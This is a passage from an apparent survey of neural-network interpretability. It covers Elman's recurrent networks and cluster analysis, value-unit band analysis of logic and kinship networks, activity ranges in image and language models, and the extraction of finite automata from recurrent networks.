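Sentences of two or three words hardly test a network's memory. Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, moved on to sentences with relative clauses, such as "boys who Mary chases feed cats". The verb "feed" has to agree with "boys", four words earlier, and not with "Mary". The vocabulary had 23 items, including "who" and a full stop, and their codes were again unrelated, so even the codes for "boy" and "boys" had nothing in common.

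The network, with 70 units in its main hidden layer, failed to learn when it received the full range of sentences from the start. Elman therefore began with 10,000 simple sentences and then raised the share of sentences with relative clauses to 25%, 50% and finally 75%, with five passes through each set. On new sentences in the final mix, the mean cosine between the network's outputs and the correct proportions for the next word was 0.852.

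After "boys who Mary chases", the network predicted a plural verb, to agree with "boys". (The article has "singular" here, apparently by mistake.) The network also predicted a verb rather than a noun, although "chases" normally needs an object after it, as in "Mary chases dogs". In this phrase the object, "boys", has already appeared.

A tree of averages would hide how the network keeps track of whether the main subject is singular or plural. To predict "feed", the hidden vector for "chases" must still encode that the main subject is plural. Averaging all the vectors for "chases" mixes sentences with singular and plural main subjects, so the difference disappears. A tree of individual tokens would preserve it, but perhaps only in the lowest branches, because the tree depends on the total distance between vectors, and whether the subject is singular or plural may change that distance only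 slightly. Elman objected that clustering gives only an indirect picture of activation space and draws attention away from how the network moves between states.

He instead applied principal component analysis to the hidden vectors and plotted each sentence as a path, word by word, along selected components:

| Component | What differs along it |
|---|---|
| 2 | Singular or plural main subject |
| 1 and 3 | Subject or object noun; whether a verb takes an object |
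| 4 | Noun or verb |
| 1 and 11 | Main clause or relative clause, and how deeply it is embedded |

For the second component, Elman compared "boy who boys chase chases boy" with "boys who boys chase chase boy". The relative clause is the same in both, but the two paths stay apart throughout it. They meet at the main verb, after which the main subject's number no longer affects what can follow.

In the plane of components 1 and 11, a relative clause traces roughly the same path as a main clause, shifted to one side. A second relative clause inside the first shifts the path again, so position reflects depth. A plot of the first few components would have missed this pattern, because the eleventh accounts for less variance than the ten before it. The shifts became unreliable after about three levels. This unreliability matters most when one clause interrupts another, because the network then has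 to return to an earlier subject. In "boy chases boy who chases boy who chases boy", depth makes no difference to the prediction, because each clause is complete before the next begins.

These plots are less conclusive than they look because Elman chose the components after examining the paths of a few sentences. With 70 components available, some are likely to separate any two sentences by chance, much as Bullinaria could separate random groups of words when there were more hidden units than words. The correct predictions show that the hidden layer stores the subject's number somewhere, but not that the output units read it from the second component.

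### The same categories without a network

The second objection applies even if training did produce the clusters. Words of the same category occur in similar surroundings, so simply counting neighbouring words might reveal the same groups. G. R. Kiss had already clustered 31 words in 1973 by what followed them in 15,000 words of mothers' speech to children, and the nouns, verbs and adjectives formed clear groups.

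Finch and Chater (1992), in *Bootstrapping Syntactic Categories*, used 40 million words from internet newsgroups. For each of the 1,000 most common words, they counted how often each of 150 very common words occurred in each of the two positions before it and the two positions after it. This gave 600 numbers per word. They compared words by rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the counts, then grouped the words by hierarchical clustering.

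The large branches of the tree corresponded to parts of speech. Smaller ones contained countries, computing terms or pairs such as "thus" and "therefore". Fewer than 5% of the words were in a branch of the wrong type. This figure somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because Finch and Chater left out words with no clear category and labelled each branch by its most common kind of word. Redington, Chater and Finch (1998) tested the method more strictly in *Distributional Information*. They applied it to 2.5 million words of adult speech, much of it addressed to children, and compared the groups with word categories from a separate source. The groups contained considerable information about the categories, even after the researchers had removed articles, pronouns and other function words from the text.

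Finch and Chater also applied the method to letters, using a small network that grouped each letter by the letters around it. With two groups available, the network separated vowels from consonants exactly. A division close to NETtalk's main one can thus be found from the order of letters in English text, without any information about pronunciation.

None of this work used Elman's sentences, so it shows only that ordinary text contains such categories. In *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Chater and Conkey (1992) trained a simple recurrent network on sentences from Elman's grammar and clustered the average hidden vector for each word. They also calculated, from the sentences alone, how often each word followed every other word, and clustered those probabilities. The two clusterings produced very similar trees. They concluded that the hidden patterns reflect the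 statistics of the training sequences "quite directly".

It is unclear, though, why Chater and Conkey's network did worse than Elman's. Its error against the correct proportions was about 0.2, compared with 0.05 for Elman's, and its tree separated nouns from verbs poorly. Chater and Conkey suggested that their input code, with one unit per word, might explain the larger error, but Elman's article describes the same kind of code. They also held that the structure of the data, not the network, limited the quality of the clusters. If so, Elman should not have obtained a clearly better tree from the same grammar.

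The groups became much cleaner when Chater and Conkey averaged the hidden-layer vectors by the word about to arrive instead of the word just received. Clustering the change that each word caused in the hidden layer worked about as well. Each of these measures corresponded to its own statistic of the text, such as how often each word precedes another. The network therefore has no single correct tree, and the analyst's choice of average determines which statistic the clusters reflect.

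### Thornton's conclusion

Thornton (1994), in *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation*, argued that if simple counts yield the same categories, cluster analyses reveal the environment in which the networks were trained and "do not primarily tell us anything about the networks in question". Thornton was replying to the hope that cluster analysis could link a network's weights and activities to the symbols and concepts of traditional theories of mind. Andy Clark, for example, thought it could play a role similar to that of a theory of linguistic competence.

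Thornton still saw value in the statistical work because it gives a theory of what the network computes, though it doesn't describe how the network does so. It also raises the possibility that many concepts rest on regularities that a statistical analysis could find. Thornton acknowledged that the evidence so far came from one domain, language, and one type of network.

One reply is that the network still has to extract the statistics. The regularities are spread over thousands of sentences, while the network receives one word at a time, as an arbitrary code, and has to store what it learns in its weights. On this view, the match between Chater and Conkey's two trees is a finding about the network because it shows that training succeeded. Chater and Conkey similarly wrote that the network was successfully sampling the relevant statistic.

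Training can also fail to extract a regularity that is plain in the data. In another of Chater and Conkey's experiments, a network had to repeat a random string of 0s and 1s after a delay. With a delay of two steps, most simple recurrent networks had a squared error of around 0.25, which is what a network would get by always outputting 0.5. A network did far better on the same task when the error was passed back through five time steps during training.

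The simple recurrent network failed because its training stops at the context layer, so it learns to keep old information only if some of it happens to be there already. In Elman's sentences, whether the subject is singular or plural also affects which words can come immediately after it, so storing it helps the network's predictions from the beginning. A random digit is of no use until the network has to repeat it. The rule "repeat the digit from two steps ago" is a very simple description of the data, but it does not describe what these networks do.

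The decay in the hidden layer after three embedded clauses is another property of the network. Elman's grammar has the same agreement rule at every depth, so the rule cannot explain the decay, though the rarity of very deep sentences in training might. When the network differs from the grammar in this way, an analysis of hidden activity can add something to an analysis of the text.

The embedded clauses also complicate the statistics. After "boys who Mary chases", the network predicted a plural verb, whereas a count based on the last two words would predict a noun, because "Mary chases" usually comes before one. Redington and colleagues note that it is unclear whether the simple statistical account extends to networks trained on grammars with embedded clauses. Thornton allowed for more elaborate statistics, including longer sequences, sequences with gaps and counts over classes of words.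 But a count over classes of words, with gaps for embedded clauses, is already close to a rule of grammar, so this broader notion of statistics contrasts less with the view that the network has learned some grammar.

### Does the network use its clusters?

Even if the network has extracted the categories, it might not use them in the form the tree suggests. A first step would be to compare the trained network with one that has random weights, since groups that appear in both cannot be a result of training. Later researchers have made this comparison with transformers, the networks behind today's language models.

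A more informative test would examine cases where the network's predictions differ from the statistics of the text. Suppose the network wrongly predicts that a lion, like a small animal, will not smash things. If "lion" also falls among the small animals in the hidden layer, the clusters explain an error that no count of the text could predict. Chater and Conkey's network had a larger error and would have suited this test, but they examined only how similar the two trees were.

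The strongest evidence would come from changing the hidden activity directly, but Elman only plotted its paths. After "boy who boys chase", a researcher could shift the hidden vector along the second component to the value it has after "boys who boys chase". If the network uses that component to determine the subject's number, its prediction should change from "chases" to "chase". A shift of the same size in a random direction should have little effect.

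Elman's experiment with "zog" came closer to a causal test, since it deliberately changed the input. But he reported only where the new word fell in the tree, not whether the network made the same predictions after "zog" as after "man". That comparison would have shown whether words that share a cluster also have the same effect on the output.

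## The logic network: reading single hidden units by their bands of activity

Few of NETtalk's hidden units had a clear role individually. Berkeley, Dawson and colleagues (1995) had more success with single units in *Density Plots of Hidden Value Unit Activations Reveal Interpretable Bands*. They trained a network on a set of logic problems and found that the activity of its hidden units fell into narrow bands, almost all of which they could interpret. Much of this result depends on the network's use of value units, an uncommon type of hidden unit.

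### Value units

In most early networks, a hidden unit's activity rises with its total input and then levels off. The usual formula is the logistic function, 1/(1 + exp(θ − *x*)), where *x* is the total input and θ is the input at which activity reaches 0.5. Once the input is well above θ, increasing it hardly changes the activity. As Dawson notes in *Artificial Neural Networks and Music* (2018), inputs of 6 and 600 have practically the same effect.

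A value unit responds only to a narrow range of total input. The version that Dawson and Schopflocher introduced in 1992 has the formula

*a* = exp(−π(*x* − μ)²)

where μ is the input at which activity peaks. Activity is 1 when *x* equals μ, 0.46 when *x* is 0.5 above or below it, and 0.04 when *x* is 1 above or below it. Training can adjust μ along with the weights.

This shape lets a single unit detect whether two things match. Take a value unit with μ = 0 and two inputs, each 0 or 1, with weights of 1 and −1. If the inputs are the same, the total is 0 and the activity is 1. If they differ, the total is 1 or −1 and the activity is 0.04. No single logistic unit can do this, whatever its weights. Logic problems depend heavily on matches, such as whether the letter in one premise also appears in another.

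Value units also tend to produce bands, and a network from *Classifying Extended Tetrachords*, a later chapter of Dawson's book, shows why. The network classifies 144 four-note chords and has one input for each of the twelve notes in an octave. In one hidden unit, the weights alternate between positive and negative from each note to the next, so six notes raise the total and the other six lower it. The unit's μ is close to 0.

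In 72 of the chords, two notes come from each set, so their weights cancel and the activity is at least 0.99. In another 48, three notes come from one set and one from the other, and the activity lies between 0.11 and 0.20. In the remaining 24, all four notes come from the same set, and the activity is 0. If every weight were exactly 0.39 or −0.39, the formula would give 1, 0.15 and less than 0.001. The gaps between the bands arise because four notes can divide between two sets in only a few ways. *Internal representation in networks of nonmonotonic processing units* (McCaughan, Medler and Dawson, 1999) works out the general geometry behind such bands and contrasts it with how logistic units divide up their inputs.

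### From bands to definite features

Berkeley, in *What the #$*%! is a Subsymbol?*, sets out the method in five steps:

1. Train a network of value units on the problem.
2. Freeze the weights, present every training input again and record the activity of each hidden unit.
3. Draw a jittered density plot for each hidden unit. Each input is a dot, and its horizontal position gives the unit's activity. The vertical position is random and only keeps the dots from covering one another.
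4. Mark the bands.
5. Find the "definite features" of each band, which are properties common to all the inputs in it.

Definite features are either unary or binary. A unary feature is a single input bit that has the same value for every input in the band. A binary feature is a pair of bits that are always equal, or always opposite, within the band. The analyst finds them by calculating each bit's average over the band and the correlation between every pair of bits. An average of exactly 0 or 1 indicates a unary feature, and a correlation of exactly 1 or −1 indicates a binary one.

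A plot of a value unit's activity can hide a distinction that its total input would show, because totals equally far above and below μ give the same activity. In the chord network, for example, chords drawn entirely from the positive set and chords drawn entirely from the negative set share the band at 0. *Observing Hidden Unit Activations* (Gunay, 2000), part of a software manual for this type of analysis, mentions that the analyst can plot the total input instead.

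### The logic network

Berkeley and colleagues took their problems from a textbook by William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen. Each problem is an argument with two premises and a conclusion, using the letters A to D, any of which may be negated. The network had to identify the type of argument and decide whether it was valid. The valid types are:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Modus ponens | If A then B; A; therefore B |
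| Modus tollens | If A then C; not C; therefore not A |
| Alternative syllogism | D or A; not D; therefore A |
| Disjunctive syllogism | Not both C and D; C; therefore not D |

The last two also have a second version, in which the second premise uses the second letter of the first premise instead of its first letter. The training set had 576 arguments, valid and invalid. The network had 14 input units, 10 hidden units and 3 output units.

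Hidden unit 8 was the easiest to interpret. It had three well-separated bands, each with a third of the arguments:

| Band | Arguments | Mean activity | Input bits 3 and 4 | Connective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 192 | 0.03 | 0, 1 | or |
| B | 192 | 0.11 | 1, 1 | if ... then |
| C | 192 | 0.82 | 1, 0 | not both ... and |

The unit's activity therefore shows which connective the first premise contains, whatever the letters and negations are. But the output units may not receive all three distinctions from it, because bands A and B are only 0.08 apart, while band C is about 0.7 higher. Unless the outgoing weights are large, unit 8 mainly affects the output by separating "not both" from the other two connectives.

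Most of the other units were harder to label. In unit 3, 456 arguments fell in a band at 0 that had no definite features. Several hidden units had a band like this near 0, and Berkeley and colleagues concluded that these bands collect the inputs to which the unit's other bands are not sensitive. Unit 3 had two more bands, one with 12 arguments at 0.81 and one with 86 at 0.99. (The three counts add up to 554, so either one of them is a misprint or 22 arguments lay outside the bands.)

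In the band at 0.99, the first letter of the first premise was also the letter of the conclusion, and the second was also the letter of the second premise. Modus tollens and the second versions of the two syllogisms follow this pattern.

The 12 arguments at 0.81 also had both of these features. In addition, their connective was "or", the first letter was negated, and neither the second premise nor the conclusion was negated. An example is "not A or B; B; therefore A". Every argument with these features is invalid. Definite features are common to everything in a band, but the overlap between these two bands shows that inputs in other bands can have them too. The method's list of features therefore does not always explain why an input falls in one band and not another.

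### Modus ponens as a combination of bands

Each argument puts every hidden unit in one of its bands, which gives a combination of ten bands. All the valid modus ponens arguments produced the same combination. Berkeley compared the features of these bands with the textbook rule, using "sign" for whether a letter is negated:

| Condition | Textbook rule | Network |
|---|---|---|
| The connective is "if ... then" | Yes | Yes |
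| The second premise has the same letter as the "if" part | Yes | Yes |
| The second premise has the same sign as the "if" part | Yes | Yes |
| The conclusion has the same letter as the "then" part | Yes | Yes |
| The conclusion has the same sign as the "then" part | Yes | No |

Berkeley attributes the missing condition to the restricted training set, which did not require the network to check it. If the analysis is right, the network should also accept "If A then B; A; therefore not B", which is invalid. Giving the network such arguments would be a simple causal test of the analysis, but Berkeley does not report one.

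Thornton's objection to cluster analysis applies here too. The rules of logic determined which training arguments counted as valid, so any network that classified them all correctly had to respond to whatever separated the valid ones from the rest. The match with the textbook rule therefore partly reflects the problem set, as does the missing condition. The bands do show how this particular network divides the task among its units. For example, one unit responds to the connective alone and another to matches between letters.

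### Are the bands symbols?

Berkeley used the logic network to examine the difference between neural networks and conventional computer programs. A program typically represents a thing with one symbol and processes it in discrete steps. In 1988, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky argued that networks work at a lower, "subsymbolic" level. A subsymbol is the activity of a single unit, and it usually takes many subsymbols to represent what one symbol would. The network processes them numerically.

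Berkeley argued that each dot in a density plot is a subsymbol in Smolensky's sense. But a dot in one of unit 8's bands also stands for a particular connective. Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon had proposed that any pattern that can denote something is a symbol, and by that definition the dot is one. David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau objected that symbols must also be able to combine into larger expressions. Berkeley accepted that the dots fail this stricter requirement and did not try to settle which definition is better. Berkeley concluded only that, if the broad definition is right, the gap between symbols and subsymbols may be smaller than people had assumed, and there is a prima facie case that networks are symbolic systems.

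### The kinship network

In *Coarse Coding in Value Unit Networks*, Piercey and Dawson (1999) thought even this conclusion was premature. They argued that bands with a simple meaning, like those of unit 8, are rare in networks of value units. As a more typical case, they offered a network trained on family relationships to answer questions such as "Who is James's father?" Hinton had devised this task in 1986.

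The network covers six families with identical family trees. Each tree gives 52 questions, 312 in total. Nine input units describe the person in the question: three give the family, one the sex, two the generation and three the person's number within the generation. The other 12 input units each stand for one relation, such as "father" or "niece". The network has six hidden units, all value units, and nine output units, which encode the answer in the same way as the input encodes the person in the question. Piercey and Dawson trained the network on all 312 questions until every output was correct, so they could not test it on new ones.

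Two of the hidden units encode the family. Unit 0 has six bands of 52 questions each, one for each family. Unit 4 has separate bands for families 1, 5 and 6, and a single band for the other three. The remaining four units respond to relations within the tree, regardless of family. Their bands often have long descriptions with many alternatives, and none of the bands that Piercey and Dawson traced for a sample question identifies the answer by itself.

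That question is "Who is Victoria's father?" Victoria is the woman with number 2 in the second generation (a man and a woman can share a number). The question falls into these bands:

| Hidden unit | Band | Questions in the band | Common feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 156 | The relation is neither aunt nor uncle |
| 2 | B | 12 | Victoria's mother or father |
| 3 | D | 36 | Spouse of a number 2 in the first generation, or parent of a number 2 in the second |
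| 5 | A | 156 | The relation is male |

Only one position in the tree, that of Victoria's father, Christopher, fits all four descriptions. Units 0 and 4 identify the family. If the question is about Victoria's mother instead, units 1, 2 and 3 stay in the same bands, unit 5 moves from band A to band H, and the answer changes to Penelope.

Piercey and Dawson call this coarse coding. It works like the overlapping circular zones that Hinton and colleagues used to locate a dot. In this example, though, units 1 and 3 add nothing for an observer, because unit 2 narrows the question down to Victoria's parents and unit 5 picks out the father. The description of unit 1's band is also too loose to be of much use, since 288 of the 312 questions are about neither an aunt nor an uncle, but only 156 of those fall in the band.

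Comparing the questions about Victoria's father and mother gives some evidence that the network uses the bands. Only unit 5 changes band between the two questions, so it probably causes most of the change in the answer, unless small shifts within the other units' bands also matter. A direct test would keep the question the same and move unit 5's activity from band A to band H, which should change the output from Christopher to Penelope.

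### The disagreement over combination

Piercey and Dawson's main objection to Berkeley was that, even where a band has a simple meaning, the output units do not combine it with others in the way a program combines symbols. They cited a contrast drawn by Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, two prominent critics of neural network models of the mind. The word "Mary" is a part of the sentence "John loves Mary", but the feature "has a handle" is not a part of the concept of a cup in the same sense. An output unit adds up weighted activities, and no identifiable part of the total is the symbol for "male" or "parent".

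Of the two family units, 0 and 4, unit 0 has a separate band for each family, so an observer can read the family from it alone. Piercey and Dawson argued that the output units still need both. Without unit 0, they wrote, the network could not give the right family for a question about family 5, even though unit 4 has a band that contains only such questions. They inferred this from their analysis and gave no measurements. In a later exchange, they added that a researcher's interpretation of a band can differ from how the output units use it. The small gap between two of unit 8's bands in the logic network shows how that could happen.

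In the later exchange, Dawson and Piercey also argued that their lesion studies, in which they deliberately damaged part of a network, counted against Berkeley's conclusion. Berkeley repeated the studies and traced the effects to Dawson and Piercey's choice of threshold function. The significant effects disappeared when Berkeley used a function closer to the one in the original work.

Much of the disagreement is about the word "symbol". Berkeley had already conceded that the bands cannot combine in the way the stricter definition requires, and Piercey and Dawson did not deny that some bands stand for something. Their objection is stronger as a point about explanation, because a list of what each band stands for is incomplete until the analyst has also worked out how the output weights use the bands. But their own account is incomplete in the same way. They infer what the output units do from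 the bands and the correct answers, without tracing it through the weights. They describe these units as finding the overlap between sets of people, which a symbolic program could also do.

### Ranges of activity in image networks

The method does not transfer easily to other networks. Dawson writes that bands sometimes occur in other types of unit, but a logistic unit switches on whenever enough features are present, so it is harder to tell from its activity which ones they are. The small, coded inputs of the logic and kinship networks also helped, because they allow only a limited number of totals. Marking bands by hand is impractical for large layers, where Gunay's manual suggests running k-means on the activity of all the hidden units at once. This is cluster analysis rather than local analysis.

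Researchers have nevertheless applied a similar idea to single units in larger networks. The activity of these units may have no gaps, so the researchers divide it into ranges themselves. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) did this for image classifiers in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*. Earlier methods had labelled each unit with the concept that best matched its highest activity, usually the top 0.5%. La Rosa and colleagues used k-means to divide all of a unit's non-zero activity into five ranges and searched for a label for each. A label could combine up to three concepts with "and", "or" and "and not".

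A unit in these networks has a separate activity level for each place in the image, so the researchers could compare the places where its activity falls in a given range with regions that people labelled "sky", "building" and so on. They scored each label by dividing the area where the two overlap by the total area they cover. The lowest range had the best average score, 0.27, compared with 0.09 for the highest, but the lowest range's labels were often vague combinations such as "black or blue or grey". When La Rosa and colleagues ran the same analysis on untrained networks, every range received labels of this kind. A label can therefore score highly just because it covers a large part of most images.

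The comparison with untrained networks also showed where training had an effect. In a sample of 128 units, 93% of the lowest ranges, 37% of the second-lowest and at most 1% of the others had the uninformative labels. In a second network, where activity can be negative, these labels were most common in the middle range, which contained values near 0. Berkeley and colleagues also found the bands without definite features at activity near 0.

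A unit's activity ranges sometimes corresponded to related concepts. Unit 455 responded to streets, in increasingly specific settings as its activity rose. Unit 368, however, responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. The researchers judged that about 85% of the units responded to unrelated concepts across their activity ranges, whereas an earlier study that examined only the highest activity had found 31%. Some increase was expected, because a unit with five labels is more likely to have an unrelated one. La Rosa and colleagues treat these figures only as an indication.

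To test the labels, they hid everything in an image except the labelled regions and compared the unit's activity before and after. The highest range scored 0.58 on average, where 1 means the pattern of activity stayed the same. The labelled regions account for part of the unit's response, but this test does not measure whether the unit affects the network's answer. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) examined that effect and found that the highest range accounts for only a very small percentage of it. Inputs that produce lower activity are often very different from the top examples and cannot be reliably predicted from them. The paper proposes describing a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, which covers its whole range with one formula instead of dividing it up.

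### Ranges in language models

Single labels have also failed for most units in language models. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote short explanations for units in the smaller model GPT-2, such as "activates for military related words". For more than 1,000 units, the explanation correlated with the unit's real activity at 0.8 or higher, but for the vast majority it did not capture what the unit did. One reason is that many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts.

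There are two ways to separate the concepts. *NeuronScope* (2026) groups the pieces of text that activate a unit by their meaning, and in one example found three distinct clusters. This can work even if all three produce the same level of activity. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, instead looked for differences in the level of activity, as Berkeley and colleagues had done. Haider and colleagues used texts with known labels, such as news articles labelled as world affairs, sports, business, or science and technology. For each unit and topic, they calculated the mean and standard deviation of the unit's activity, and defined the topic's range as all values within 2.5 standard deviations of the mean.

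The activity for each topic formed roughly a bell curve. These curves overlapped little in the units that responded most strongly to a topic and heavily in the least responsive units. The meaning of the texts changed gradually with the unit's activity. In one unit of Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, articles near the mean of the science and technology range were about computer chips. Those near the upper edge mixed technology with business, and those near the lower edge mixed it with sports or world news. These ranges therefore lack the clean gaps found in value units.

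Haider and colleagues then ran a causal test. They selected the units most active for one topic, 50% of the layer in GPT-2 and 30% in Llama, and set them to 0. In one version they always did so, and in the other only when a unit's activity fell within the topic's range. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the news articles and for DBPedia-14, a set of encyclopedia texts in 14 categories:

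| Model and texts | Units set to 0 | Target topic | Other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | Always | −87.1 | −15.5 |
| | Only within the range | −84.9 | −6.3 |
| GPT-2, DBPedia-14 | Always | −81.0 | −15.4 |
| | Only within the range | −78.2 | −1.5 |
| Llama, news | Always | −93.4 | −66.0 |
| | Only within the range | −93.5 | −48.4 |
| Llama, DBPedia-14 | Always | −99.2 | −91.2 |
| | Only within the range | −98.6 | −66.3 |

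Turning the units off only within the range removed the target topic almost as completely as keeping them always off, and did less damage to the other topics and to Llama's general text prediction. On Wikipedia articles, Llama's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 7.0 to 12.8 when the units for a news topic were always off, but only to 8.0 when they were off within the range.

This pattern follows largely from how Haider and colleagues defined the ranges. If the curves are bell-shaped, about 99% of a unit's values for the target topic lie within the range, so the two versions have nearly the same effect on that topic. For other topics, the second version changes fewer values and should do less damage, but the difference depends on how much the curves overlap. If the curves for two topics are equally wide and their means are two standard deviations apart, 69% of the second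 topic's values still lie within the first topic's range. Such overlap may be why Llama lost so much accuracy on the other topics.

The experiment confirms that these units carry information about the topic and that the models depend on them, but it does not show that different ranges of activity affect the models' output differently. A researcher could test this by moving the units' activity from the sports range to the business range while a model processes an article about sports, then checking whether the model classifies the article as business.

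## Recurrent networks: turning clusters into a state machine

Like Elman, Wermter (2000), in *Knowledge Extraction from Transducer Neural Networks*, found cluster trees too static to show how a recurrent network moves from one hidden vector to the next. Since around 1990, researchers have gone further by treating each cluster as a state and recording how each input moves the network from one state to the next. This gives a small program that anyone can run on new input and compare with the network.

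### Finite automata

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states. It begins in a start state and reads one symbol at a time. Its next state depends only on its current state and the symbol it has just read. If it ends in an accepting state, it accepts the string, and otherwise it rejects it. The following automaton accepts strings with an odd number of 1s:

| Current state | After a 0 | After a 1 |
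|---|---|---|
| Even (start) | Even | Odd |
| Odd (accepting) | Odd | Even |

On the string 1011, the machine moves to odd, odd, even and odd, so it accepts the string. Two states are enough for strings of any length because the machine doesn't have to store the number of 1s.

Like a finite automaton, a simple recurrent network computes its next state from only its previous state and the current input. Every such network is trivially a finite automaton, because computers store numbers with limited precision. As *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) points out, a network with *D* hidden values of *k* bits each has at most 2^(*kD*) states. For three hidden units and 32 bits, that is about 8 × 10²⁸. An automaton helps explain a network only if it has far fewer states than this.

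### A network that learned a small grammar

Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland (1989), in *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks*, trained a network of Elman's type on strings from a grammar that psychologists had used to study human learning. The grammar is itself a finite automaton:

| Node | Possible letters and the nodes they lead to |
|---|---|
| Start | T → 1, P → 2 |
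| 1 | S → 1, X → 3 |
| 2 | T → 2, V → 4 |
| 3 | X → 2, S → 5 |
| 4 | P → 3, V → 5 |
| 5 | End of string |

Each letter appears twice, with different possible successors, so the network cannot predict the next letter from the current one alone. The network had six input units, three hidden units and six output units. Cleeremans and colleagues trained it to predict the next letter in 60,000 random strings of 3 to 30 letters. They counted a letter as predicted if its output unit's activation exceeded 0.3.

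The trained network made no errors in any of three tests. Given 70,000 strings of random letters, it accepted the 0.3% that were grammatical and rejected the rest. It accepted all 20,000 strings in a separate grammatical set, and it predicted the right successors at every step of strings more than 100 letters long.

Hierarchical clustering of the hidden vectors grouped them by the grammar node the string had reached, regardless of the current letter. Within each group, the vectors divided further by the path taken to the node, which a finite automaton does not record. The match with the grammar also depended on the network's small size. Networks with more hidden units than the task required could pass the same tests without clusters that clearly matched the nodes.

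Kolen's random-weight network, whose hidden vectors clustered by the last two letters, used this same grammar. In this grammar, the last two letters always determine the node. For example, "TX" leads to node 3 and "XX" to node 2. A network that remembered only two letters would therefore have passed all three tests. Kolen concluded that the clusters appear without training, and that training mainly adjusts how the output units use them. But random weights explain only part of the tree. They do not explain why the trained network grouped vectors for different letters, such as the P, T and X that can all lead to node 2, since the random network's clusters divided first by the latest letter.

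In another experiment, a network failed to separate two states that the grammar distinguishes. In this larger grammar, the last letter of a string depended on the first, and the part in between was the same whichever letter came first. An automaton for this grammar needs two copies of the middle part, one for each first letter. After training on 2.4 million letters, a network with 15 hidden units predicted both endings regardless of how the string had begun. When Cleeremans and colleagues made some letters slightly more likely in one copy than in the other, the network got 66.9% of the endings right and 11.3% wrong, and predicted both about equally in the remaining 21.8%. As with Elman's sentences, the network kept early information more easily when that information also helped with the next few predictions.

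### The extraction procedure

Cleeremans and colleagues compared their clusters with a grammar they already knew. Giles, Miller and colleagues (1992), in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, built the automaton from the hidden activity itself. Their networks read a string of 0s and 1s, and one unit signalled at the end whether to accept it. The networks were "second-order", which means that each weight multiplies the product of a hidden unit's activity and an input unit's activity. In effect, each symbol has its own set of weights. The procedure has six steps:

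1. Divide each hidden unit's range, from 0 to 1, into *q* equal intervals. With *N* hidden units, this cuts activation space into *q*^*N* cells.
2. Make the cell that contains the network's starting vector the start state.
3. Feed the network each possible symbol from there and note the cell in which the new hidden vector falls. A new cell becomes a new state. For a cell already visited, record only the transition.
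4. Repeat this for every new state until no new cells appear. A state is accepting if the output unit is on there.
5. Minimise the machine by merging states that no further input could tell apart.
6. Test the machine on strings, and repeat the procedure with other values of *q*.

Suppose a network with one hidden unit tracks whether the number of 1s is odd. The unit's activity starts at 0.08, rises to 0.92 after a 1 and falls to 0.14 after a second 1, while a 0 hardly changes it. With *q* = 2, the procedure finds the two-state machine described earlier. With *q* = 10, 0.08 and 0.14 fall into different cells and become separate states, but minimisation merges them because they lead to the same outputs from then on.

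Giles and colleagues tested the procedure on a random 10-state automaton that they had not looked at. They trained two networks with 10 hidden units and two with 6 on 1,000 strings, and three of the four learned them all. The procedure extracted the same 10-state machine from one of the larger networks at *q* = 2 and from the successful smaller one at *q* = 2, 3 and 4. The other machines all differed from one another, and most had more than 100 states. They chose the small machine that kept recurring, and it was the unknown automaton. It classified all 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols correctly, while each of the networks made some errors, usually on less than 1% of the strings.

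### A machine that beats its network

Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, examined this difference on longer strings. They trained 25 networks with eight hidden units on each of five training sets, all from a random 10-state automaton, and extracted machines with *q* from 2 to 10. They kept only "consistent" machines, those that classified every training string correctly. The table gives the average error on random strings of 1,000 symbols:

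| Training strings | Networks | Smallest consistent machine | Other consistent machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.59% | 0.02% | 4.41% |
| 700 | 7.68% | 0.92% | 6.79% |
| 300 | 25.89% | 12.39% | 24.93% |
| 100 | 47.47% | 37.38% | 40.82% |
| 50 | 60.24% | 41.70% | 40.97% |

The networks fail on long strings because small deviations in their hidden activity can build up from step to step until a vector lands in the wrong region. The state machine records only the current region, not a position within it, so these deviations don't build up.

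This is useful to anyone who wants the rule rather than the network, because training finds the rule approximately and extraction removes the drift. But the machine is flawed as an explanation of the network. The table measures errors against the original automaton, so a machine with 0.02% errors must disagree with a network with 4.59% errors on at least 4.57% of the strings. The machine can help explain why the network is usually right, but it mispredicts the network's output exactly where the network fails.

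The machine is also accurate partly because of how Omlin and Giles selected it. They chose the smallest machine that fitted the training strings, a preference for simplicity that did not come from the network. With 1,000 training strings, the other machines from the same networks that fitted those strings made nearly as many errors as the networks did.

On natural text, the extracted machine was easier to read than its network but left out some of what the network had learned. Schellhammer, Diederich and colleagues (1998), in *Knowledge Extraction and Recurrent Neural Networks*, replaced the words of 106 sentences from a school reading book with ten categories, such as noun and verb, and trained a network with nine hidden units to predict the next category. They ran k-means on its hidden vectors and made each cluster a state. The same cluster and input often led to several different clusters,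 so they kept only the most frequent transition. The network predicted 69% of the categories correctly. The machines' accuracy rose from 43% with 6 states to 60% with 18, and more states did not help. A simple count of which category follows each pair of categories reached 62%.

### Kolen's objection

In *Fool's Gold* (1994), Kolen argued that extraction can produce a finite automaton even when the network does not work like one. In automata theory, two states are the same only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input. The extraction procedure treats two hidden vectors as the same state because they are close together, but in a recurrent network, nearby vectors can later move far apart.

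Kolen demonstrated this with a network of three hidden units that output A or B, depending on the sign of one unit. He started it from 1,000 points within 0.01 of a single position. By the seventh step, some points gave A and others B, and by the fiftieth, they had spread over the whole region in which the network operates.

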